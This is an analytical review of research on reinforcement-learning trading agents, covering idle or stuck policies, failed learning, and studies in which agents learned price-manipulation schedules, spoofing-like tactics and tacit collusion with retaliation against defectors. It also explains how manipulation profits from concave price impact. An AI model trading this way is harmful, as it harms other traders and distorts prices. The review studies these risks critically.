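An idle trading agent may be following the best policy rather than being stuck. When every trade has a cost, the best policy usually includes a *no-trade region*, a range of signals too weak to justify the expense. *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization* (2020) trained DDPG agents on problems with known solutions. In the version with proportional costs and a quadratic risk penalty, the agents recovered this region with high precision. Sometimes the best policy may be never to trade. The market makers that Mohl and colleagues trained on a year of orders for Amazon shares mostly stayed out of the market, and none made a net profit. Mohl and colleagues think never trading was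 probably optimal under their reward. Their simulator cancelled the agent's unfilled orders at every step, so the agent kept losing its place in the queue.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that agents can fail to trade when they should, in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*. They simulated a market with a slowly fading signal that predicts the next return, and computed a close approximation to the best policy. Changing position by one unit cost 1.5 times the average size of the predicted return, so a typical trade was profitable only if the agent held the position for several steps. They then trained 50 PPO agents, giving them the exact signal. Eleven kept their existing position in many states where the best policy would trade. These eleven lost an average of 0.356 per step relative to the best policy, compared with 0.030 for the other 39.

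All 50 agents had the same reward and algorithm, so the eleven failed to learn a policy that was available to them. The count depends on how failure is measured. When Zeng and colleagues judged all the agents on a common set of states and doubled the share of missed gains that counts as a failure, only one of the eleven still failed. All eleven still failed when each was judged on the states it actually visited.

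A second experiment, in which the agents saw only a noisy version of the signal, gives evidence on whether such agents are at a local optimum. Zeng and colleagues took decisions where an agent wrongly held its position, made it trade once, and then let it continue with its original policy. The single trade made things worse for 99.3 per cent of the missed gains, weighted by size. A trade costs money at once, and it pays off only if the agent's later decisions suit the new position. But replacing the whole policy with a better rule based on the same observations improved all 50 agents, by 0.245 per step on average.

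Isolated corrections failed and a coordinated change succeeded, as one would expect near a local optimum. But Zeng and colleagues also tried a rule that chose whichever action looked best if the old policy then resumed, and it also improved all 50 agents, by 0.024 per step. Some small improvements were still available, which suggests a plateau or unfinished training more than a strict local optimum, though the experiments don't identify the cause.

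On real prices, the same kind of agent had the opposite problem and traded too much. Zeng and colleagues trained 50 PPO agents on Bitcoin prices from 2021 to 2023 and added a rule that sometimes made them take a position and keep it for an hour. In 2025 the rule improved the results of 46 of the 50 agents, by an average of 1.35 per cent a day. Almost all of the improvement came from lower trading costs, while earnings before costs fell slightly.

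### A correct reward that PPO failed to learn from

In most trading tasks, nobody knows the best policy, so it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the reward, the training or the market. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training agents on a game that mathematicians had already solved.

In the game, a broker takes orders from an informed trader, who has a signal about where the price is heading, and from other clients, whose orders arrive at random. These orders change the broker's inventory, and the broker trades in the open market to bring it back towards zero. Fast trading is expensive, but slow trading exposes the broker to price changes. The broker's final score is its cash plus the value of its inventory, minus the square of the inventory. The best trading speed at any moment is a weighted sum of five quantities,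 including the broker's inventory, the signal and the current flow of client orders, with weights that depend on the time left.

Wong and Campajola derived the reward from this score. The reward at each of the 5,000 steps in an episode is the change in the score, leaving out the unpredictable part of the price movement. That part averages zero whatever the broker does, so removing it reduces noise without changing which policies are best. They confirmed that the rewards add up to the right total on average. They also checked that dividing time into steps made little difference. Trading speeds in the original solution and the exact solution for the stepwise game differed by about 0.003, on a scale from −100 to 100.

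A PPO agent replaced the broker, and five copies of each version were trained for four million steps. Some agents saw everything, while others could not see the informed trader's signal and inventory. Some had an ordinary network, and others had one with a memory of earlier steps.

| Information | Broker | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Known solution | 0.1303 |
| Full | PPO, ordinary network | −7.060 |
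| Full | PPO, network with memory | −39.194 |
| Partial | Known solution with estimates of the hidden quantities | 0.1297 |
| Partial | PPO, ordinary network | −21.680 |
| Partial | PPO, network with memory | −24.108 |

Based on a rough calculation from the published settings, a broker that never trades would score about −40, nearly all of it from the final inventory. The ordinary network with full information had therefore learned most of what hedging can achieve, but it was still far from the known solution. The network with memory scored about the same as a broker that never trades. A simple estimate of the hidden quantities was enough to score 0.1297, so missing information can't explain the poor results with partial information.

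To find the cause, Wong and Campajola first trained the same kinds of network directly on the right actions. The ordinary network learned them with a typical error of about 2 and stayed close to the solution when it controlled the broker. The network with memory also learned them, but some copies went badly wrong once they were in control. This test used the game without random client orders, in which PPO with the ordinary network had also come fairly close to the solution. A network that can represent this simpler rule can probably represent the full one, because client orders add only one more term to the weighted sum, but the experiment didn't show this.

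The critic was a more likely cause. At 120 test states, Wong and Campajola compared trading speeds 10 above and 10 below the agent's choice, simulating the rest of the episode 32 times for each. The critic agreed with the simulations about which speed was better in 51.7 per cent of cases, no better than chance. When they excluded pairs that were too close to distinguish, agreement was 49.3 per cent. Yet the critic did distinguish states with good prospects from those with bad ones. A single action among 5,000 changes the total return very little, so a critic can predict returns well overall and still give no useful guidance on which action to take. PPO also learns from the rewards it receives, so the poor ranking is a plausible but unproven cause of the failure.

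One experiment tested potential-based shaping with the true value of each state as the potential, the best potential a designer could have. The average score rose by 1.57 with shaping, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs of agents improved. Five pairs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Shaping also made the reward at each step about 75 per cent more variable.

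Multiplying every reward by 100 had a much clearer effect. The PPO agents' average score, measured in the original units, fell from −5.75 to −34.99, and it fell for all five seeds. Scaling the rewards doesn't change how policies rank, so the difference must have come from the training process.

Wong and Campajola also started PPO from the known solution and let it learn adjustments. With the game unchanged, the score stayed the same within the margin of error. When they halved the cost of trading, the adjustments improved the score in all five runs but closed only 2.2 per cent of the gap to the new best policy. Under this reward, PPO could stay at a good policy, at least with smaller updates and a critic trained beforehand, but it could not reach one from scratch.

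The failure is therefore in learning, because a known policy scores far higher under the same reward the agents trained on. But this doesn't prove that they were at a local optimum. Wong and Campajola didn't measure the true gradient at the policies their agents reached. The agents could have been on a plateau, or a poor critic could have made the gradient estimates too noisy to show the right direction. They may also have explored too narrowly. In the failing runs, the random variation in trading speed started with a standard deviation of about 1, compared with about 20 in the successful runs without client orders.

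There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the agent is stuck in a local optimum. The game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and earlier work has proved that gradient methods reach the best policy for some problems of that type. Those proofs don't cover PPO with a neural network and a learned critic, so they don't settle whether this agent can get stuck. Evidence of a local optimum would require exact or very precise gradients at the final policy, and a demonstration that small changes in every direction lower the score.

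## Can an agent rewarded for profit learn to manipulate prices or to collude?

Most of the trading agents described so far earned less than they could have. An agent can also profit in ways that harm other traders, because a profit reward counts a dollar gained by moving the price the same as a dollar gained by judging it correctly. One agent may learn to move a price for its own benefit, which is *manipulation*, or several agents may learn to compete less than they could, which is *collusion*.

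### How a trader can profit from its own price impact

A *round trip* is a series of trades that begins and ends with no shares. A trader who knows nothing about where the price is heading should expect to lose money on one, because trading has costs. If the round trip has a positive expected profit, that profit can only come from the trader's own effect on the price. Huberman and Stanzl formalised price manipulation this way in 2004, without reference to lies or intent.

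Whether such a round trip exists depends on *permanent impact*, the part of a price change that remains after the trade. Suppose a share costs $100 and every order trades halfway between the prices before and after it. A trader buys four shares one at a time, and each purchase raises the price by $1. The shares cost $100.50, $101.50, $102.50 and $103.50, or $408 in total, and the price is now $104.

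If impact is proportional to size, selling all four shares at once pushes the price back to $100. The trader sells at an average price of $102, receives $408 and makes no profit. If impact instead grows with the square root of size, selling four shares lowers the price by only $2, so the trader sells at an average price of $103 and receives $412. The $4 profit comes from whoever bought those shares at the raised price.

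Square-root impact is *concave*, so doubling an order less than doubles its effect on the price. A trader can therefore buy in small pieces, which move the price a lot per share, and then sell in one block, which moves it little per share.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent would learn to do this. In their model, a trade of *v* shares (positive for a purchase) moves the price permanently by θ|*v*|^δ in the direction of the trade. It also worsens the trade's own price by κ|*v*|. The expected cash from a round trip is

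$$\mathbb{E}[X]=-\sum_{t}\theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta}\sum_{j>t}v_j-\kappa\sum_t v_t^2$$

The first term is positive when the trader pushes the price up before selling, or down before buying. If δ is 1, impact is proportional to size, and because the trades add up to zero, the formula reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[X]=-\left(\kappa-\tfrac{\theta}{2}\right)\sum_t v_t^2$$

With proportional impact, every round trip loses money if κ is more than half of θ. Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003, which would make manipulation impossible, but they made it possible by setting δ to 0.1. This makes impact extremely concave, so an order a thousand times as large moves the price only about twice as much. Many studies have found concave impact for individual trades, but they measured the immediate effect, whereas this model makes the whole effect permanent.

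### An agent that bought for 20 steps and sold on the last

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a DDPG agent on 500 episodes of 21 steps. The agent's inputs were its inventory, the step number and the price, and it had to end each episode with no shares. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything on the last step.

The rival methods used the correct form of the price model but estimated θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each traded at an even pace. An optimiser then found the best round trip for the estimated values. For comparison, the researchers calculated two plans from the true values, one restricted to a single buying speed and a single selling speed. The table gives the average cash per round trip in 1,000 new simulations, in units of 0.0001.

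| Volatility | DDPG | Estimated from 500 orders | Estimated from 5,000 orders | True values, two speeds | True values, any speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 32 | 48 |
| 0.003 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 14 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 13 | 23 |

DDPG's profit was statistically significant at the two lower volatilities. At the middle volatility, it beat both rivals that had to estimate the model, but at the lowest it lost to the rival that estimated from 5,000 orders. The estimates were inaccurate because random price moves hid the shape of the impact. At the highest volatility, the average estimate of δ from 500 orders was 0.99, which would mean almost no concavity.

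The comparison is uneven, because the figures for the estimated models average 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, while those for DDPG seem to come from a single trained agent at each volatility. At the middle volatility, DDPG's results are more significant than those of the true-value plans mainly because the agent held a smaller position and so took less risk. The highest volatility was the realistic one, based on Microsoft's shares in April 2018, and there no method made a significant profit, even with perfect knowledge of the market.

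### Did the agent discover manipulation?

In this model, buying *v* shares at a price *S* changes the trader's cash by −*Sv* − κ*v*², but the step reward printed in the paper is +*Sv* − κ*v*². The price term has the opposite sign, so an agent that buys one share at $10 pays about $10 and receives a reward of about +10.

Tsaknaki and colleagues use this reward to explain why the agent buys first. The reward at a single step is highest when the agent buys *S*/2κ shares, which is always a positive number. At a price of $10, that is about 16,700 shares, although the agent could trade at most 15 per step. When they reversed the sign of the price term to match the cash flow, the agent sold first. This suggests that the printed sign is not a misprint and that the agent was trained with it.

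The model is symmetric between buying and selling, so selling first and buying back later earns as much expected cash as the reverse. An agent that had learned only from price impact could have settled on either direction, but this agent followed the direction favoured by the sign of the reward.

Discounting would produce the same pattern with no price impact at all. The agent trained with γ = 0.99. Under the printed reward, it receives the share price for each purchase and pays it back at the sale, up to 20 steps later. Buying one share in each of 20 steps and selling all 20 at the end therefore earns

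$$S\left(\sum_{t=0}^{19}0.99^{t}-20\times0.99^{20}\right)=S\,(18.21-16.36)=1.85\,S$$

before trading costs, even if the price never moves. With the sign reversed, selling first earns the same amount. The rule that the agent must end with no shares then forces the final trade. In a pump-and-dump, this agent would have had to learn only the pump.

The schedule still made real cash in testing, and the sign doesn't explain that. A plan that buys *a* shares in each of 20 steps and sells them all on the last has an expected cash flow of

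$$0.021\,a^{1.1}-0.126\,a^{2}$$

The plan makes a profit only if *a* is below about 0.137. At the limit of 15 shares per step, it would lose about 28. The spread of DDPG's test results implies that it bought roughly 0.05 shares per step, which is close to the best size for this plan. The printed reward gives DDPG no incentive to trade so little, and the paper doesn't explain why it did.

The experiment therefore shows that DDPG arrived at a schedule that profits from price impact, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent learned the schedule from that profit. Repeating the training with permanent impact switched off would help settle the question. If the agent still bought for 20 steps and sold on the last, it could not have learned to do so from price impact.

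The schedule also wasn't the best available, since by the paper's own formula, buying for 18 steps and selling over the last three would earn about twice as much. The result depends heavily on δ. With square-root impact (δ = 0.5) and the other values unchanged, buying for 20 steps and selling on the last could earn at most about a fiftieth of what it earns here.

### How much earlier simulations built in

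Researchers who simulate manipulation must build a market that can be manipulated, but they differ in how much of the strategy they also give the agent. In a 2016 study described by Tsaknaki and colleagues, Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave their agent a list of honest and manipulative actions, including *spoofing*, which is placing orders one means to cancel. For example, a trader who wants to sell may place large buy orders, wait for others to take them as a sign of demand, sell at the higher price and cancel the buy orders. The agent only had to learn when such actions were profitable, given the trading costs, the penalties and the number of other orders in the market. The study therefore provides evidence about incentives, but little evidence about whether an agent would invent spoofing.

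In 2020, Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-scoring strategies, in an artificial market where some traders bought whenever the price had been rising. The algorithm found that it could buy, let these trend-followers push the price higher and then sell to them. Mizuta had not given it pump-and-dump as an option, but the trend-followers never learned from their losses.

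*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) also used evolutionary search. A network with only 162 weights and no memory learned to repeat a cycle of four phases, "accumulate", "push", "wash" and "distribute", and earned an average of 50 per cent across 20 test runs. The paper attributes the cycle to the square-root shape of the price impact. Keeping an agent simple therefore does not prevent it from learning to manipulate prices, although a network this small would not necessarily find such a cycle among traders who adapt.

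Tsaknaki and colleagues cite work on spoofing by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) for the warning that a learning algorithm may converge on strategies that distort prices without anyone having intended it. Spoofing is harder to study than a pump-and-dump because its profit comes from how others respond to orders that never trade. A simulator that replays old orders, like the one Spooner and colleagues used for market making, contains no such responses, so an agent couldn't learn to spoof there, and testing it there couldn't show whether it would spoof in a live market.

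### Why trading less can earn more

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price, and each share either of them buys raises the price by $1. They pay the final price for all their shares, so a trader who buys *x* shares while the other buys *y* earns (12 − *x* − *y*)*x* dollars.

| | Shares bought | Profits | Gap left between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 4 |
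| Both hold back | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 | 6 |
| One defects | 4.5 and 3 | 20.25 and 13.50 | 4.5 |

The first row is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither trader can earn more by changing only its own order. Both would earn more in the second row, but each could then earn still more by defecting. Economists call profits above the competitive level *supra-competitive*. Here, those profits come from whoever sells the shares too cheaply, and the price becomes a worse guide to the share's value.

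If the game repeats, a threat can make holding back worthwhile. Suppose one trader's defection makes both compete forever afterwards. Holding back is then at least as good as defecting if

$$\frac{18}{1-\gamma}\ge 20.25+\frac{16\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma\ge\frac{20.25-18}{20.25-16}\approx 0.53$$

So the discount factor, which designers often treat as a technical setting, can determine whether this threat would work.

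Economists first found such threats in simulated shops. As Koulouris and Campajola describe in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026), Calvano and colleagues (2020) had independent Q-learning agents set prices in a repeated game. The agents could not communicate, and each was rewarded only for its own profit. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other retaliated by cutting its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. High prices alone could mean that the agents had failed to learn to compete, but the retaliation suggests that they had learned behaviour that keeps prices high.

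### Two routes to the same profits

Cheating on a collusive arrangement is harder to detect among traders than among shops, because shops can see each other's prices while traders usually see only the price that everyone's orders produce together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied collusion under this condition in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. In their model, several Q-learning agents know what an asset is worth and trade it repeatedly. *Noise traders* buy and sell at random. Another group of investors buys when the price is low and sells when it is high, but does not try to infer the asset's value from the price. A market maker sees the total of the agents' and the noise traders' orders and sets the price. The agents learned to trade less aggressively than they would under competition, for one of two reasons depending on the market.

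When there was little random trading and prices responded only weakly to information, the agents learned to punish deviations from cautious trading. If the price strayed far from the level that cautious trading would produce, they traded aggressively for a while, which lowered everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues prove that this kind of strategy can be an equilibrium for fully rational traders in such a market. They also prove that it can't be an equilibrium when prices are efficient, or when there is a lot of random trading, which makes it hard to distinguish defection from noise.

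In those other markets the agents still earned supra-competitive profits, but they had not learned a punishment strategy. Their high profits came from an error in their estimates. A Q-learning agent updates its estimate by mixing in each new result with a weight called the *forgetting rate*. If that weight stays at 0.1, the latest 22 results make up 90 per cent of the estimate, however long the training lasts.

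In the example above, random trades that raise the price by $2 reduce the profit on an order of 4.5 shares by $9, but on an order of 3 shares by only $6. Larger orders therefore have more variable profits. After a run of bad luck with large orders, the agent underestimates their profit and stops using them, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. After a run of good luck, it overestimates their profit but keeps using them, and later results correct the estimate. Because underestimates last longer than overestimates, all the agents become cautious.

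Dou and colleagues call the two routes collusion through "artificial intelligence" and through "artificial stupidity". They respond differently to changes in the market:

| | Learned punishment | Shared learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| More random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Discount factor closer to 1 | More collusion | Little change |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore information | Noise traders |

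The distinction between successful and failed optimisation also applies to several agents. An agent that holds back because its rivals would punish it has learned to maximise its reward, given how they behave. If it holds back because it underestimates the profit from large orders, it is stuck and could earn more by placing them, just as Jueng's agent could have earned more by walking past the pit. Unlike that agent's mistake, however, this one is profitable as long as the rivals make it too. In the example, each trader earns 18 if both are too cautious and 16 if both optimise correctly.

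A lower forgetting rate reduces the bias, so better learning should weaken the second kind of collusion but not the first. Dou and colleagues also let the agents choose how sophisticated their algorithms were. The agents could settle together on less advanced ones, even though any one of them would have gained by upgrading alone. Competition between firms therefore may not remove the bias.

### Sellers who retaliate

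These agents kept their estimates in tables. For deep agents, the closest evidence comes from order execution. In *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026), two agents each sell 100 shares over ten steps, starting at a price of $10. Every sale lowers the price for both. Each agent gains by selling before the other pushes the price down, so competition makes both sell too early. The published settings imply the following costs for each $1,000 holding, relative to selling everything at the starting price.

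| | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell evenly | $13.00 | $13.00 |
| Nash equilibrium | $13.66 | $13.66 |
| First sells early, second evenly | $11.63 | $15.75 |

Agents that had to fix their whole schedule in advance learned the Nash equilibrium. Agents that saw the current price, their inventory and the time stayed close to it, even with a network designed to give the price more weight. When the agents could also see earlier prices and their own earlier trades within the episode, both often had costs below the Nash level but above those of selling evenly. Training for up to 60,000 episodes didn't bring their costs to either level. The same price can result from different sequences of trades, so an agent without this history has less information about what the other has done.

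A cost below the Nash level isn't proof of collusion. Koulouris and Campajola also tried a version in which an agent's temporary impact affected only its own price. In that version, agents with fixed schedules appeared to beat the Nash equilibrium, although they couldn't react to each other. Their schedules in fact matched the equilibrium of the original version.

In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola therefore looked for retaliation. They trained ten pairs of PPO agents for 40,000 episodes each, and both agents' costs were below the Nash level in all ten pairs. They then trained a new agent against the pairs' average schedule to find a profitable way to defect. In each original pair, they forced one agent to make the first trade of that defection, then let both agents continue with their learned policies.

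The other agent sold more in steps two to five and less afterwards, which hardly changed its own cost but lowered the price while the defector still had shares to sell. In every pair, whichever agent defected, the defector lost more from this response than it had gained by defecting.

This is good evidence that the learned policies deter this particular defection, but the rest of the interpretation is less certain. The result held in all 10,000 test cases, but these amount to about 20 independent ones, because random price movement was close to zero and the 500 test episodes for each pair were nearly identical. Koulouris and Campajola read the decline in defections after about episode 18,000 of training as a sign of successful deterrence. But the agents' random exploration was also shrinking until episode 30,000, and that alone would make accidental defections rarer.

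The retaliation also wasn't the best response available. Koulouris and Campajola found other schedules that would have cost the retaliating agent less and hurt the defector less. An agent that optimised perfectly would choose one of those, which would weaken the deterrent against defecting. The threat seems to work partly because the agents haven't finished optimising, so this case mixes the two routes that Dou and colleagues separate.

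### Would this happen in a real market?

Random price movement is probably the biggest obstacle to collusion enforced by punishment. In the execution game, selling one extra share permanently lowers the price by 0.01 per cent. Tsaknaki and colleagues took a daily volatility of 2.6 per cent from Microsoft's shares, which implies a typical move of about 0.8 per cent in a tenth of a day. An agent could hardly detect its rival's extra sale among moves of that size, let alone punish it, though larger orders would be easier to detect. The theory of Dou and colleagues raises the same doubt about punishment, but it also implies that noise makes collusion through shared bias more likely.

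The simulated victims also never adapt. When two traders hold back in the earlier example, a third who knew the share's value could buy 3 more and earn $9. Dou and colleagues find that collusion through punishment weakens as the number of informed traders grows. They also deliberately give their agents little information, and call their study a qualitative proof of concept.

A firm that executed one such order per trading day would need about 160 years to complete 40,000 training episodes. Firms can train agents in simulators instead, but each agent then enters a market of rivals it has never trained with. Koulouris and Campajola tested each agent with its training partner, so their results don't show whether agents trained separately would also cooperate.

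Similar agents may find it easier to collude. Dou and colleagues gave all their agents the same algorithm and settings, which they say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They argue that real trading systems may also be alike, because firms build on similar models or buy from the same suppliers. They also point to empirical work by Assad and others linking pricing algorithms to higher prices in markets for ordinary products. This evidence makes collusion harder to dismiss as an artefact of simulation, but none of the studies of trading described here uses data from learning agents in a real market.

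Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say from the outset that their agents have no agreement, communication or intent. Some economists use a different test. According to Koulouris and Campajola, Harrington's account of collusion centres on strategies that reward cooperation and penalise departures from it. Agents that punish defectors meet that test without any agreement, but agents that are merely too cautious don't. Brown's objection is therefore strongest when applied to the overcautious agents, although other traders may lose just as much from their behaviour.

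### Whose objective is wrong?

So far, the true reward has meant what the designer or owner wants. Suppose an owner wants profit within the law but rewards the agent for profit alone. If the agent learns to spoof, the reward was misspecified in the ordinary way, because it left out the owner's wish to stay within the law.

Now suppose the owner cares only about money and faces no penalty. The reward then matches the owner's goal exactly, and the same spoofing agent has done what its owner wanted. The harm falls on traders whose interests were never part of the objective. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost that one party's actions impose on others. For a regulator who wants prices to reflect what things are worth, the reward is badly misspecified in both cases.

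The designer can't repair it simply by subtracting other traders' losses. Measured against what a share finally turns out to be worth, and leaving out fees, one trader's gain equals the losses of the others. Such a reward would be zero whatever the agent did, including when it traded honestly on good information. Manipulation differs from skilled trading in how the profit arises and in what it does to the price, and the account balance records neither. (Who is liable for it is a question for the next section.)

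A designer can in principle find a single agent's bad reward without training anything. Collusion is harder to foresee because, when several agents are learning, the best policy for each also depends on what the others have learned. In the earlier example, buying 4.5 shares is best if the rival always buys 3, but buying 3 may be best if the rival retaliates. Both policies follow from the same profit reward, so a designer who inspects each agent's reward separately will find nothing wrong.

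The owner of a colluding agent also has little reason to look for a fault. Earlier tests for a bad reward began with behaviour that the owner disliked, or with a return below what was possible. A colluding agent shows neither, because its profit is higher than competition would allow. If its caution comes from a learning bias, a careful engineer might correct the bias in every agent the firm supplies and see all of their profits fall.

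## Who bears the cost when a trading agent fails, and what do the rules require?

When a trading agent colludes, its owner profits at the expense of other traders. When an agent gets stuck in a local optimum, or trains on a reward that omits a risk, the loss usually falls on the owner or the owner's clients. Many agents reacting to the same event in the same way can also harm the whole market, even when each does what its owner wanted.

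| Harm | What goes wrong | Who pays first | Evidence on learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading losses | A stuck agent, a misspecified reward or misleading training data | The owner or its clients | Simulations, official warnings |
| Distorted prices | A profit reward that ignores other traders, or a learning bias that several agents share | Other traders | Simulations, official warnings |
| Instability | Many agents react alike, or one learns to profit from stress | Anyone who has to trade during the stress | Official warnings, with simulations under way |

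### Losses to owners and clients

An agent's job determines whose money it loses. A firm that trades with its own capital bears the loss, while a fund passes it on to its investors. When a bank executes an order for a client, the client gets whatever price the agent achieves. Suppose a bank's agent sells $500 million of shares a day for clients, at prices 0.02 per cent worse than a better policy would get. The clients lose $100,000 a day, but nobody knows what the better policy would have earned, so the loss appears in no account and an agent stuck in a local optimum can go on causing it for years.

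Automated errors can also cost money very quickly. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, updated its order-routing software but missed one of eight servers, and obsolete code on that server began sending orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The software had not learned anything and had no reward function, so the case shows only how quickly automated trading can lose money.

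The Bank of England warns in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that a neural network trading without constraints could take positions that expose its firm to substantial losses. Many markets have too little good data, so a network may behave unexpectedly when conditions differ from those it trained on. Risk managers may also not understand why the network holds a position, which makes it harder to decide whether to close it. The Bank based this warning partly on conversations with trading firms, and presents it as a possibility.

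A documented loss by a deployed agent would be better evidence, but outsiders would rarely hear of one. A firm that published such a case would alarm its clients, show rivals how it trades and invite questions from regulators. It might not know the cause. Supervisors may not see much more. The Bank listed reports of AI-related incidents among the sources it might use in future. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, told the G20 in October 2025 that limited data and a lack of transparency made some AI risks particularly hard to monitor. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that such failures are rare.

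### How many firms let learning agents trade?

In April 2025 the Bank of England thought that autonomous trading models were not yet in widespread production. High-frequency traders and some hedge funds used neural networks and other learned models, but mostly to predict prices, and with rules and human oversight. Such a model is trained to reduce its prediction error on past data. It may fit that data too closely and lose money, but its training does not reward it for moving prices. The firms' experiments suggested that no single technique did best across tasks, even compared with older strategies.

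Some banks have gone further and use deep reinforcement learning to execute orders. Examples are JPMorgan's LOXM, which became public in 2017, and Royal Bank of Canada's Aiden, launched in 2020. Order execution is the share-selling agent's task, and it limits what can go wrong because somebody else has already decided what to sell and how much.

Surveys give a rougher picture of how much autonomy firms give AI. In 2024 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, found that 55 per cent of firms' uses of AI involved some autonomous decision-making and 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results of their October 2026 survey. Of the firms that answered in full, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions under human control, 46 per cent used agents that could act within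 defined restrictions, 22 per cent used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy.

The two figures of 2 per cent can't be compared directly, because the earlier one is a share of AI uses and the later one is a share of firms. Neither measures how many firms let an agent trade, let alone one trained on profit. Many of the agents in the newer survey may be language models that handle documents or customer queries.

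Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Learning agents could therefore probably do only limited harm to markets today, but how much they could do in a few years depends on decisions that firms haven't yet made.

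### When many agents sell together

An agent that sells when prices fall may be limiting its owner's risk, exactly as its designer intended. Suppose that each time the price falls by 1 per cent, every such agent sells enough to push it down by another 0.08 per cent. The agents then react to that fall as well, and so on. With *n* agents, *k* = 0.08 and an initial fall of *s*, the total fall is

$$s\,\big(1+nk+(nk)^2+\dots\big)=\frac{s}{1-nk}$$

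as long as *nk* is below 1. One agent turns a fall of 1 per cent into 1.09 per cent. Ten turn it into 5 per cent, and twelve into 25 per cent. With thirteen, each round of selling is larger than the one before, and the fall continues until other buyers step in or the exchange stops trading. A firm that tests its agent alone would see only the 1.09 per cent.

Fixing each agent's reward separately wouldn't necessarily help, because selling as prices fall may be the right policy for each owner. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, similarly warned in November 2026 that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each system operated as intended.

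Similarity between firms' models may help their agents collude, and it also makes the agents more likely to react alike. Breeden adds that the effect could be worse if agents' objectives drift from their original goals. But better models might help firms manage risk, so fewer have to sell in a crisis. The Bank of England also cites an FSB suggestion that investment managers could use AI to offer more customised portfolios, which would make investors' holdings less alike.

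Some officials worry that a trading agent could learn to cause or worsen market turbulence because turbulence can raise its reward. A market maker, for example, may earn a wider spread in turbulent markets. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that neural networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock", as Reuters (2024) reported. The Bank later added that models might act to make stressful events more likely. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

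These warnings rest on reasoning about incentives and on simulations like those in the previous section, not on a reported case of a learning agent destabilising a market. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The later warning is about what could happen, so it doesn't contradict his earlier assessment of the risk at the time.

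Several recent warnings about AI in finance concern risks other than trading losses. In the Federal Reserve's November 2026 survey, 87 per cent of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but the worries CNA reports were cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and disappointing AI earnings. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to align and control individual agents and groups of them, but it links this to cyber and operational risks, not to trading losses. According to *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, a post on elmerdata's personal blog, the FSB's letter to the G20 of 31 August 2026 also concentrated on cyber risk and did not declare autonomous agents a systemic risk.

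More direct evidence may come from Project Logos, in which the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements put AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers want to know which design features lead to herding. The agents are language models, though, so the results may not apply to an agent that has learned to trade from a profit reward. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank has pointed to this sort of work in answer to critics in parliament who accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach.

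### Does a learned strategy have an intent?

When an agent manipulates a price, its owner's liability may depend on whether the law defines the offence by someone's intent or by the effect of the orders. Since 2010, US law on spoofing in futures markets has prohibited bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Honest traders cancel most of their orders too, so cancelling alone does not prove spoofing. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban, said in 2013 that recklessness is not enough to violate it.

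The first criminal conviction under this law shows how prosecutors can prove intent. In 2015 a jury convicted Michael Coscia, who had used an automated program to place large orders on one side of the market and small ones on the other. On one exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders were filled, but fewer than 0.1 per cent of his large ones. His programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act like a decoy.

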